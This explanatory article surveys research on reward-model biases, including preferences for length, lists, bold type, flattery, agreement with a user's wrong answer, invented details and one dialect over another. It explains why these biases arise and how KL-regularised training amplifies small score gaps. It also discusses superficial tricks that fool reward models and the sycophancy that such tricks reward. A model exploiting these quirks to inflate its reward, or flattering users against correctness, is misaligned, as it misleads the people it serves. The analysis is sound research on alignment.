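The reward models preferred the longer version in most pairs, while people preferred the shorter one in about two thirds. These shares don't measure how strong the preferences were, and the human share is based on only three votes per pair. If 61% of people would choose the shorter version of every pair, three votes would still favour the longer version in 34% of pairs by chance, almost exactly the share Bharadwaj and colleagues observed. A faithful reward model would never prefer the longer version in that case, so the models could be preferring it too often by as much as 60 percentage points instead of 26.

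The annotators agreed with one another about as often as they would have by choosing at random, which suggests that many of these pairs were close. They scored 71.9% on length and 74.1% on flattery on the paper's agreement measure, where three people choosing at random would score 75%, or a few points less if some of them voted for a tie. Close pairs also make the paper's "miscalibration rate", the share of pairs where the reward model and the majority disagree, hard to interpret. Even a perfect reward model would disagree with the majority on about half of the pairs where people's preferences are evenly split.

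Newer reward models may instead prefer shorter responses. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models picked correct answers to maths problems over wrong ones. The correct answers were about 171 words long, or about 477 when padded, and the wrong ones about 184. A reward model that ignores padding would pick the correct answer equally often with or without it. An older model, built on the small language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance with the normal answers but usually picked the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models picked the correct answer less often when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. These results may not apply to tasks such as writing ad copy or metaphors, and Fein and colleagues say that this trade-off is harder to measure on open-ended requests.

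### Lists, bold type and emojis

Reward models' preference for lists is the one that people most clearly share. Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models scored the more structured response higher in 89.5% of pairs, and people preferred it about as often. The models and people disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs, far fewer than for any other feature. The comparison counts only which version scored higher, so it doesn't show whether the score gaps were the right size. It is also unclear what the less structured versions looked like, because the paper's appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be, which is probably a copying error.

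How much a reward model favours lists also depends on the request. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, tested seven formatting features on the same Skywork model that penalised padded maths answers. They had three language models rewrite each response with and without the feature, so both versions in a pair carried the rewriter's habits. The Skywork model favoured only bold type on 512 varied prompts, but it also strongly favoured lists on 64 requests for how-to guides. Readers may well share this preference, since numbered steps are easier to follow, but Wang and colleagues didn't ask them.

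They also didn't ask people about bold type, so it is unclear how much of that preference is the model's own. The preference does seem to recur in reward models. According to Wang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues earlier found that another Bradley–Terry reward model heavily favoured bold text, and scored emojis and exclamations lower.

### Jargon, vagueness, flattery and hedging

Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models scored the version with jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, but people preferred it in only 20.9%. A reward model can therefore score a feature too highly without favouring it overall, because it doesn't penalise something that readers dislike.

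For vagueness, the researchers compared broad overviews of a topic with answers that covered a few aspects in detail. The questions were about research on language processing, so three of the paper's authors judged the pairs. They agreed with one another more than the annotators did on any other feature, and the reward models' scores went against their majority choice more than half the time. This is strong disagreement, but the judges knew what the researchers were looking for.

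People preferred the flattering version in about half of the pairs, and reward models scored it higher slightly less often than that. Language models used as judges favoured flattery more often than people did. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since superseded, chose the flattering version in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs. Developers who use such judges to label preference pairs could train the same preference into a reward model.

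Apart from a friendly tone, reward models sometimes favour agreement with a user's mistake. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The best of the five models favoured the user's wrong answer 24% of the time, and the DeBERTa model did so 63%. One of Malik and colleagues' own reward models reached 58%. These answers aren't equally good, but if agreement with the user can outweigh correctness, it could plausibly also decide between two acceptable answers.

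Fein and colleagues also put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without this hedge. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one wasn't, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The researchers argue that a wrong answer is better hedged, but they didn't test whether readers agree. Hedging can be a matter of taste on open-ended requests, where one reader may find a tentative interpretation of a poem honest and another may find it weak.

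### Dialect

Reward models can also favour one dialect over another when the content is the same. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, compared how 17 reward models score African American Language and what the paper calls White Mainstream English. They translated 1,843 sets of prompts and responses from RewardBench into African American Language with a program that follows fixed rules of grammar and spelling. All 17 models gave the translated responses lower scores, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. When both responses in a pair were in African American Language, the models' accuracy at choosing the better one also fell, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

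It is hard to tell how much of the difference in scores is due to dialect. In an earlier evaluation of the translation method, students who spoke African American Language rated its output 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. The reward models may have penalised odd spelling, as the reward model in Reber and colleagues' experiment penalised typos.

Mire and colleagues therefore also scored 2,365 pairs written by people, mostly Twitter posts with translations into mainstream English. Six reward models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language, and two showed no significant difference. The posts weren't answers to anything, so the researchers had to leave the prompt blank, which makes this test weaker too. Together, the results are good evidence that reward models are sensitive to dialect, but weaker evidence that they consistently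 prefer mainstream English in natural text.

Nobody asked people which version of each response they preferred, so how much more the models favour mainstream English than people do is unknown. The difference would also depend on who was asked. If most annotators speak mainstream English, a reward model could match their preferences perfectly and still give a lower score to a response that speakers of African American Language find just as good. Mire and colleagues report that the models tend to favour mainstream English even when the prompt is in African American Language, and they call for research with its speakers on what an assistant should do.

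### One-word answers

Rewriting can only test the features that a researcher thinks of, but when the answer is a single token, researchers can test every possible answer. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma, including word fragments, emojis and pieces of computer code.

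The smallest model, with two billion parameters, gave some of its highest scores to "love", "felicity", "wonder", "hope" and "bliss". These are all reasonable answers and hard to rank, but the model scored "love" 4.34 and "bliss" 3.92, a gap that predicts a 60:40 preference for "love". Capitalisation also changed the score, with "LOVE" at 4.56 and "Love" at 4.28, which predicts a 57:43 preference for "LOVE".

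Among the lowest-scoring words were slurs and words for violent crimes, but also "pathologist", at −9.25. Christian and colleagues found low scores across the models for references to some identity groups, such as "Jews" and "Black people". They suggest this may be a side effect of training reward models to avoid harmful content. If annotators mostly see these words in hateful text and reject that text, the words themselves may receive low scores.

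The reward models' rankings broadly agreed with those from EloEverything, a website where people vote on which of two things they value more. However, the models overvalued frequent tokens. If this also holds for whole sentences, typical wording will score higher than equally good but rarer wording. The models were also more sensitive to differences among high-scoring tokens than among low-scoring ones. If people agree more about bad answers than about good ones, the opposite would be better.

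The pattern depends on how the question is phrased. When Christian and colleagues asked about something positive, the scores differed more among positive words than among negative ones, and a negative question reversed this. Reward models are not usually used to score one-word answers, and nobody knows how well these preferences carry over to a paragraph, though the researchers found similar biases when they used an optimisation method to search for answers several tokens long.

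### Searching for unknown preferences

For longer responses, researchers have started to automate the search for these features. Wang and colleagues gave a language model responses with their scores and had it suggest features that might explain the high scores. Their program tested each suggestion on rewritten pairs, kept the features that the reward model favoured and a judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5) disfavoured, and prompted the language model for variations on them. The final test covered 17 features and confirmed for 10 of them that the reward model favoured the feature and the judge disfavoured it.

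The Skywork model favours extra space between words, a preference that people don't share. The program found this after a typo in one response led it to test spelling errors, which lowered the model's scores, and then repeated words, which lowered them further. It then tested extra space between words, which raised scores by 0.91. Triple spaces raised them by 0.41, even though the judge preferred the triple-spaced version in only 3% of pairs. The prompts asked for the assistant's opinions on politics, but the preference also appeared on most of the other conversational topics.

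Another search, which used questions about made-up events, led Wang and colleagues to test whether the reward model favours false but plausible details. Adding such details raised scores by an average of 2.52, which predicts a preference of about 93:7 for the responses containing them. The judge preferred those responses in only 16% of pairs. The higher scores seem to conflict with the preference for vagueness that Bharadwaj and colleagues found, but they tested older models on different questions. A reward model that can't check the facts might also score both kinds of response as thorough.

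*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test. A language model suggests why one response outscored another. A rewriter then adds the suggested feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower-scoring response's score rises and the other's falls. Once trained on the results, the language model gave explanations that passed 38 to 48% of the time, compared with 35 to 38% for GPT-4o. If rewrites moved scores up or down at random, about 25% of explanations would pass, so some of the successful ones probably passed by chance.

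This method found six suspicious preferences in an older reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. The model appeared to favour padding, formal wording, repeating the user's details back to them, mentioning related topics nobody asked about, assertive phrasing, and precise statements of uncertainty. An example of formal wording is changing "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%". The list came from only 50 response pairs, and language models did the filtering, so these preferences are better treated as hypotheses than as measurements. Hedging such as "I'm not entirely sure" may lower a score while a precise statement such as "80–90% confidence" raises it, although the two findings come from different reward models.

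*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes a related method that uses reinforcement learning to turn a reward model's behaviour into a readable scoring rubric.

### Shared and peculiar preferences

The evidence is strongest that reward models in general favour flatly stated answers and agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues found both preferences in all five models they tested, although three of the five came from the same Skywork family. The four reward models that favoured lists and extra length all learned from the same 80,000 preference pairs, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Two separate studies found a preference for bold type.

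Reward models differ in whether they prefer longer or shorter responses, and in which dialect they prefer in human-written text. Wang and colleagues tested only one Skywork model, so the preference for triple spacing may be peculiar to it. Christian and colleagues found that rankings of one-word answers differed considerably between reward models, including models from the same developer. Swapping one highly ranked reward model for another may therefore change which of several good answers scores highest.

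Reward models may also favour the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable each of 4,800 responses was under one language model than under a group of others, and correlated this with the reward models' scores. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but for individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, some positive and some negative. The study calculated these correlations over many prompts and did not rewrite the responses to vary only their style, so they may partly reflect differences in content.

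Recent reward models resist some, but not all, of these features better than older ones do. In He and colleagues' tests on RewardHackBench, which measures whether superficial tricks can fool a reward model, a small Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored 76.9 out of 100, while two older models each scored 70.2. It scored higher than they did on style (80.3, against 74.6 and 72.0) but slightly lower on surface features (79.3, against 81.8 and 81.3). The larger Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Llama favours bold type, triple spaces and invented details.

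The language model that a reward model is built on also seems to affect which responses it favours. Fein and colleagues tested three Skywork-Reward-V2 models that were trained the same way from different language models, and these favoured a user's wrong answer 24%, 31% and 43% of the time. The model at 43% was by far the smallest, so size may explain part of the difference. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) report that reward models also differ in the values they favour, and trace this to the language models they were built on.

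## Why do scores differ when quality does not?

A reward model could learn to score two responses equally if its preference data included pairs that people had called equal, but developers usually throw those pairs away. The scores for equally good responses then depend on the labels for other pairs, on annotators' shared leanings, and on the language model that the reward model was built from.

### Developers discard ties

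In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) had four language models answer 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each model answered each question six times, with a different set of retrieved passages each time, and only half of the sets contained the necessary evidence. Comparing the four models' answers in pairs in each of these 600 cases gives 3,600 comparisons.

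Another language model labelled each answer for whether it attempted the question, whether the passages supported it, and whether it was correct and complete. The first label on which two answers differed decided the winner. If the passages lacked the evidence, the answers were compared only on whether they declined to respond. The researchers discarded the ties and kept 1,220 comparisons, about a third of the total. Some discarded pairs contained two bad answers, because two invented answers to an unanswerable question also tie.

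Leaving out ties makes existing score gaps larger. Suppose 100 people compare two birthday messages, and 60 call them equal, 30 prefer A and 10 prefer B. If each tie counts as half a vote for each message, A gets 60% and the gap is 0.41. Without the ties, A gets 30 votes out of 40, or 75%, and the gap is 1.10. If the 40 people with a preference had split evenly, the gap would be zero either way.

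Some developers also remove pairs in which one response is only slightly preferred. In *IRPM*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models that write a critique before giving a score. They started with more than 40,000 human comparisons and kept about 21,000, after removing those with weak preferences and some very long ones. In a test with a smaller model, removing the weak preferences raised average accuracy on two benchmarks from 70.7% to 72.9%. They suggest that weak preferences add noise. That may be true, but every pair in these benchmarks has a designated winner, so the test doesn't measure whether the model got worse at recognising near-ties.

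Song and colleagues also wanted fewer ties in their model's scores. The model gave both responses the same score in 8.2% of benchmark pairs. Averaging two sampled scores per response reduced this to 2.3%, and averaging eight reduced it to 0.47%, while overall accuracy rose from 77.2% to 81.4%. Every pair in the benchmark has a winner, so a tie can't be correct. But averaging eight noisy scores would also break most ties between equally good responses, since the two averages would rarely be identical.

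Benchmark developers remove ties too. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), a benchmark of responses to prompts with images, three experts compared each pair of long responses to general requests. The researchers excluded pairs that most of the experts called equal and pairs on which all three disagreed. The remaining pairs don't necessarily differ in quality. If each expert had picked "first", "second" or "equal" at random, a majority would still have preferred one response in 52% of the pairs.

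### One label per pair

Many of the remaining pairs have only one label. The table compares the Bradley–Terry loss for a single label favouring A with the average loss for ten labels split six to four.

| Score gap in favour of A | Loss with one label | Average loss with a 6:4 split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 2.01 |

Training on the ten labels settles at a score gap of 0.41, but training on the single label keeps widening the gap, whether the annotator had a strong preference or almost no preference.

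One way to limit the gap is regularisation, which here means a penalty on large scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, add λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores, because the loss may otherwise have no minimum. For a single pair with one label, the gap g then settles where

σ(−g) = λg / 2.

The gap between the two scores is about 2.1 when λ = 0.1 and about 3.9 when λ = 0.01. Its size depends on the developer's choice of λ and does not reflect a difference in quality between the responses.

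Not every penalty on scores limits the gap between them. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) penalises the square of the sum of a pair's two scores. This fixes the arbitrary constant that could otherwise be added to every score for a prompt. But the sum stays the same when one score rises as much as the other falls, so the gap can still grow without limit.

In practice, much of the limit on the score gap comes from using the same network for every pair, and the strength of that limit depends on what the network can recognise. Suppose ten how-to guides each have a list version and a prose version, with one label per pair, and six of the labels favour the list. If the network can distinguish the versions only by layout, it has to give all ten pairs the same gap, and the best fit is a lead of 0.41 for the list. If it can also recognise a particular phrase in each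 guide, it can give the list version a lead of 5 in six pairs and the prose version a lead of 5 in the other four, which reduces the average loss from 0.67 to 0.007. This network's score for a new guide may then depend on which of those phrases the guide contains.

Song and colleagues ran into a related problem when they trained one version of their reward model with reinforcement learning. They based its reward on the estimated probability that the preferred response would win, which rises with the score gap. The scores kept spreading apart until training collapsed. They attribute the collapse to the incentive to widen the gap even when the responses were already ranked correctly, and to an algorithm that rescales rewards within each group of samples. Training was more stable when they rewarded each score only for being on the correct side of the other response's average. Ordinary reward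 models use a different training method, so this result doesn't show how much their gaps grow.

### Style that accompanies quality

More labels don't help if better responses in the training data also tend to share a style. Suppose a reward model's score depends on two features, quality (q) and headings (s), each of which is either 0 or 1:

r = w_q·q + w_s·s.

In every training pair, one response is good and has headings, while the other is poor and has none. If annotators choose the good one 90% of the time, the best-fitting gap between their scores is 2.20, so the weights for quality and headings must add up to 2.20. The data don't determine the split, so weights of 2.20 for quality and 0 for headings fit as well as weights of 1.10 each. A common form of regularisation, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, favours the even split.

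The model then scores two equally good responses, only one of which has headings:

gap = 1.10 × (1 − 1) + 1.10 × (1 − 0) = 1.10.

Because the two responses are equally good, the whole difference in their scores comes from the headings. The model predicts that annotators will prefer the response with headings 75% of the time, even if they never cared about headings.

Real data are less tidy. Some poor responses have headings and some good ones don't, which lets a model separate the two features if it can recognise quality. But detecting a heading is much easier than checking a legal claim. Suppose the model can't judge quality at all, the better response has the headings in 80% of pairs, and annotators choose the better response 90% of the time regardless of layout. The response with headings then wins in

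0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

of pairs, and the model learns a gap of 1.05 in favour of headings. Another million labels of the same kind would only make the estimate of 1.05 more precise. A model that can partly recognise quality would probably end up with a smaller gap, but not zero.

Franzone and colleagues found this kind of problem in their legal data, where preferred and rejected responses differed in length. They added training pairs that balanced the lengths. The best mix of these and more general pairs improved accuracy by up to 25.6 percentage points over the untrained starting model. The general pairs may account for part of the gain, but the researchers identify length differences as a key bias in the data. The same mechanism could explain why some reward models favour long responses and others favour short ones.

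### Familiar wording

Even if style and quality were unrelated in the responses, annotators might share a taste that has little to do with how useful a response is. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that annotators favour familiar text. They base this on psychological research which suggests that people like things they have seen before and judge easily processed text to be truer and better. They call the tendency typicality bias and model it as

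r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α·log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x).

Here r_true is the usefulness of response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a language model without preference training would write that response. The weight α measures how strongly annotators favour typical text. The error term ε(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the scores of two responses to the same prompt. If the responses are equally useful, their scores differ by α times the difference in their log probabilities.

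To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which each response has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of responses with the same prompt and correctness rating, and tested whether the more probable response tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. They averaged each response's log probability over its tokens so that long responses wouldn't seem improbable just because of their length.

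The estimate of α was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with probabilities from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. If one response is more typical than the other by one standard deviation of the differences in typicality, its odds of being the more helpful one are 1.42 or 1.47 to 1, which is a win rate of about 59%, or a score gap of 0.35 to 0.39. In a second analysis, which used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted statistically for correctness, α was 0.46 and 0.49.

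The estimates can't go directly into the formula because they are weights on the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole response. For two responses of 200 tokens each, a weight of 0.57 on the average gives the same predicted gap as a weight of about 0.003 on the total. Putting 0.57 into the formula would therefore overstate the effect by a factor of 200.

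Zhang and colleagues also took 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and counted how often five smaller language models assigned the preferred response a higher probability. The shares ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%. The lowest is hard to distinguish from chance, but most are clearly above it. However, these pairs weren't matched for correctness, and GPT-4 produced the labels in one dataset.

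The HelpSteer analysis is stronger, but responses with the same correctness rating can still differ in quality, since a typical response may also be clearer or more coherent. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that text sampled to be improbable is often defective, though being hard to predict isn't itself a defect. It cites earlier work which found that the quality of generated text falls at both ends of the probability range. Some of the less typical responses in HelpSteer may therefore have lost because they were garbled. Length could also affect the result, since later words in a long response are often easier to predict, which raises its average predictability. Matching the pairs for coherence and length as well would be a stricter test.

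The analysis also uses a language model's probabilities as a stand-in for what the annotators found familiar, instead of measuring it directly. Jiang and colleagues' perplexity results are also consistent with a preference for predictable text, but they don't separate familiarity from fluency either.

Replacing human annotators with a language model may not remove the bias. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that language models used as judges overrated probable text in two tasks, describing structured data and correcting grammar. Collecting more labels would not help either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that a reward model that estimates people's preferences perfectly can still favour conventional responses.

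### Readers with different tastes

A score gap can appear even when annotators don't share a taste. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on choices from a mixture of people, without knowing who made each choice, ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the average share of people who would choose it over each alternative. The proof assumes that labels are unlimited, all pairs are compared equally often, and the model can give any response any score.

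Suppose readers rank a long, a medium and a short explanation of inflation. Half the readers are students, who like the long one best, then the medium, then the short. The other half are in a hurry and like the medium one best, then the short, then the long.

| Comparison | Students choose | Hurried readers choose | Overall split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium or long | Long | Medium | 50:50 |
| Long or short | Long | Short | 50:50 |
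| Medium or short | Medium | Medium | 100:0 |

Readers split evenly between the medium and long explanations, so their scores should be equal. But the medium explanation has a Borda count of 75%, the long one 50% and the short one 25%. If all three comparisons are equally common, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are 0.76, 0 and −0.76. The model therefore predicts that 68% of readers will prefer the medium explanation to the long one, when only 50% do.

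The medium explanation scores higher than the long one because of how each compares with the short one. Everyone prefers the medium explanation to the short one, so nobody ranks the medium one last, and its score rises. The long explanation beats the short one only half the time. No set of scores can match all three comparisons, because their log odds don't add up to zero around the loop. Without the short explanation, the medium and long ones would score the same. The gap between two responses can therefore depend on which other responses happened to be in the dataset.

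Borda count also doesn't reflect how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are in this group, and that each of them loses 1 point of benefit from the information while each of the others gains 4. The losses and gains cancel out, so the answers with and without the information are equally good on average. But if every user votes for the answer that suits them, the split is 80:20, and the reward model scores the answer with the information 1.39 lower.

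Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the model's ranking matches average benefit under certain conditions, mainly that people's deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every response. The Pell Grant example fails this condition because the information matters far more to some people than to others. In general, no method can reliably recover average benefit from comparisons alone, because a vote doesn't record how much the voter stands to gain.

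The researchers saw a similar averaging effect in real data. They trained reward models on an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, then tested the models on prompts written to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for a model trained on both.

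### The starting language model and the random seed

Where labels don't determine which response should score higher, a reward model may keep the tendencies of the language model it was built on. Christian and colleagues investigated this in 2026 by having ten reward models, each built on Llama or Gemma, score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Psychologists had classified the words as relating either to agency, meaning individual achievement ("success", "freedom"), or to communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "friends").

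Agency words and communion words are both acceptable answers, but the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than the Gemma-based models did. On average, the Gemma-based models' top ten answers contained five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models' top ten contained 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The same difference appears in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma themselves assign to these words. It was present even in the versions that had only been pretrained, so it can't have come from the preference labels. The researchers then trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical preference data and settings. The difference was largest at the start of training and stopped shrinking about a third of the way through a run with 77,000 preference pairs.

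In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to largely remove the difference. Even then, reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from those built on the other two. Two reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs also showed a large difference. That team's training method preserves the language model's ability to generate text, and it may have preserved the model's leanings too.

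Christian and colleagues do not establish exactly how the values carry over. One plausible reason is that few preference pairs bear on a choice such as "freedom" or "love", so training on the labels does little to change the model's initial ranking. Most of the evidence concerns one-word answers, so the effect on longer responses is less certain.

Two reward models can also differ because of randomness in training. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines their initial weights and the sample of training text. For each task, the researchers then trained five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 at each size.

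The 25 models were almost equally accurate on test data similar to their training data. At the largest size, they chose the more helpful assistant response 69.2% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 percentage points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Two models choosing at random would disagree 94% of the time, so the reward models still agreed much more often than chance. If several of the 16 responses were about equally good, small differences in scoring could have changed the winner.

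Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more, which suggests that pretraining has a lasting influence even when only the seed changes. The largest T5 model in this comparison had three billion parameters, so today's reward models may disagree by a different amount.

### Which causes give a consistent direction?

If annotators choose at random between equally good responses, having a single label per pair raises some score gaps and lowers others. This noise averages out over many pairs. Leaving out ties does not by itself favor either response, but it amplifies any existing bias.

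When a style goes with quality in the training data, or readers share a taste for familiar wording, reward models trained on similar data are likely to learn the same preference. Mixing readers with different tastes also shifts scores in a consistent direction, as long as the mix of readers and the set of compared responses stay similar. Reward models built from the same language model may also share a preference that comes from that model.

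A reward model may prefer river metaphors to weaver metaphors because of the random seed used to train it, and training another model with a new seed might reverse that preference. But once a developer has chosen a reward model, the preference no longer varies randomly. It can affect every comparison between the two kinds of metaphor, and it will push the policy the same way each time.

Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces only the biases that differ between them. Suppose five models all score familiar wording 0.35 higher, and each also has its own accidental bias, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging reduces the standard deviation of the accidental part to about 0.22 but leaves the shared 0.35 unchanged. Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging made scores more reliable, but all the models in one group still gave a high score to the same wordy reply that didn't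 answer the question.

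## How does a small score gap change what a trained model writes?

If 60% of readers prefer a river metaphor to a weaver metaphor, a reward model that accurately reflects their preferences scores the river 0.41 higher. A language model trained on that score might use the river metaphor 60% of the time or almost every time. In standard reinforcement learning, the outcome depends mostly on β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Other methods use only which response scored higher, so a tiny gap can affect training as much as a large one.

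### The best possible policy

For a single prompt, the usual objective for a policy π is

J(π) = average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here r(y) is the score of response y, and the average is over the responses the policy writes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the same responses. It is zero if the policy matches the reference model, and it grows as the policy shifts towards responses the reference model rarely writes.

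The policy that maximises J is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the objective leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so every other policy does worse.

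The reward model, the reference model and β therefore fix a target before training starts. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examine what this target looks like. Their main tool is the ratio of two responses' probabilities, in which Z cancels:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × exp((r_A − r_B) / β).

After training, the odds that the model writes A rather than B are the reference model's odds multiplied by an exponential function of the score gap. Because the gap is in the exponent, even a small gap can change the odds a lot.

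### A 60:40 preference

Suppose the reference model writes two types of response, A and B, equally often, and 60% of people prefer A. Suppose also that every A scores 0.41 higher than every B, which is the correct gap for that preference on the Bradley–Terry scale. At β = 1, the odds of A over B are 1.5 to 1, so the optimal policy writes A 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the policy writes A 98.3% of the time. At β = 0.05, the odds are about 3,300 to 1.

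| Share of people preferring A | A's share at β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 69.0% | 98.2% |
| 55% | 55% | 88.1% | 98.2% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |

Throughout this table, the reward model predicts people's preferences perfectly, but the policy still uses A far more often than people prefer it.

The penalty allows this because it is smaller than the gain in score. If A and B start out equally common, never writing B gives a divergence of only ln 2, or 0.69. At β = 0.1, this takes 0.07 off the objective, while writing only A raises the average score by 0.20. The penalty would be larger for writing text that the reference model would almost never produce.

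GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that value, a gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring response more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the same gap means that 52.5% of people prefer the higher-scoring response.

How strongly a training run favours A depends on both β and the scale of the scores, because only the ratio of the scores to β affects the target. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. A β of 0.001 would be mild for a reward whose gaps were a thousand times smaller than Bradley–Terry gaps.

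The formula also applies to each prompt separately, so a gap can matter even if it isn't systematic. Suppose the gap between rivers and weavers varies randomly from prompt to prompt, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy would use one of the two metaphors more than 95% of the time on about 77% of prompts, with rivers dominant on half of these and weavers on the other half. Both metaphors would appear across many prompts, but sending the same prompt repeatedly would usually produce only one. With a systematic preference, the same metaphor would tend to dominate on every prompt.

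Some training methods use a different penalty, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's. Researchers often expect this "forward" version to preserve more variety. GX-Chen and colleagues show that its optimum is

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a constant slightly above the highest score. They conclude that variety depends mainly on β, the scores and the reference model, and less on the type of penalty. In the 60:40 case, the forward penalty gives A 89% at β = 0.1 and 94% at β = 0.05. B therefore keeps a share of almost 6% at β = 0.05, where the usual penalty leaves it 0.03%. The same β needn't mean the same strength for both penalties, but the forward version does seem to suppress the lower-scoring type less severely. It still makes B rare if β is small enough, with a share of about 0.1% at β = 0.001.

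### Equal scores keep the reference model's imbalance

If A and B have the same score, the exponential equals 1 and the odds are the same as under the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two equally good answers, one of which is 15 times as likely as the other before training. It is still 15 times as likely under the optimal policy, whatever the value of β.

Suppose the reference model writes a river metaphor 40% of the time, a weaver metaphor 10% of the time and something poor the other 50%. If both metaphors get the same high score, the optimal policy with a small β writes almost nothing poor, so about 80% of its responses use river metaphors and 20% use weaver metaphors. Both are twice as common as before, and river metaphors still outnumber weaver metaphors four to one. A reward model that gives equally good responses the same score therefore preserves the reference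 model's ratio between them.

Unequal scores can offset an existing imbalance. If the reference model writes A four times as often as B, but B scores 0.41 higher, the two types are equally likely in the optimal policy when

β = (r_B − r_A) / ln(π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) = 0.41 / ln 4 ≈ 0.29.

With a larger β, the policy still produces A more often than B because the reference model did, but never by more than the original four to one. With a smaller β, it produces B more often because the reward model scores B higher, and A's share falls to 6.5% at β = 0.1 and about 0.1% at β = 0.05. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in a small simulation with two peaks in the reward, at 0.75 and 1. The formula predicted a switch from one peak to the other at β = 0.132, and the trained policy made that switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

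### Preference collapse

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) ask when a policy would reproduce the preferences that a perfect reward model has learned. They first consider training without any penalty. If 51% of people prefer A and 49% prefer B, A scores slightly higher, and a policy that maximises the average score writes only A. They use the term "preference collapse" for this near-total disregard of minority preferences.

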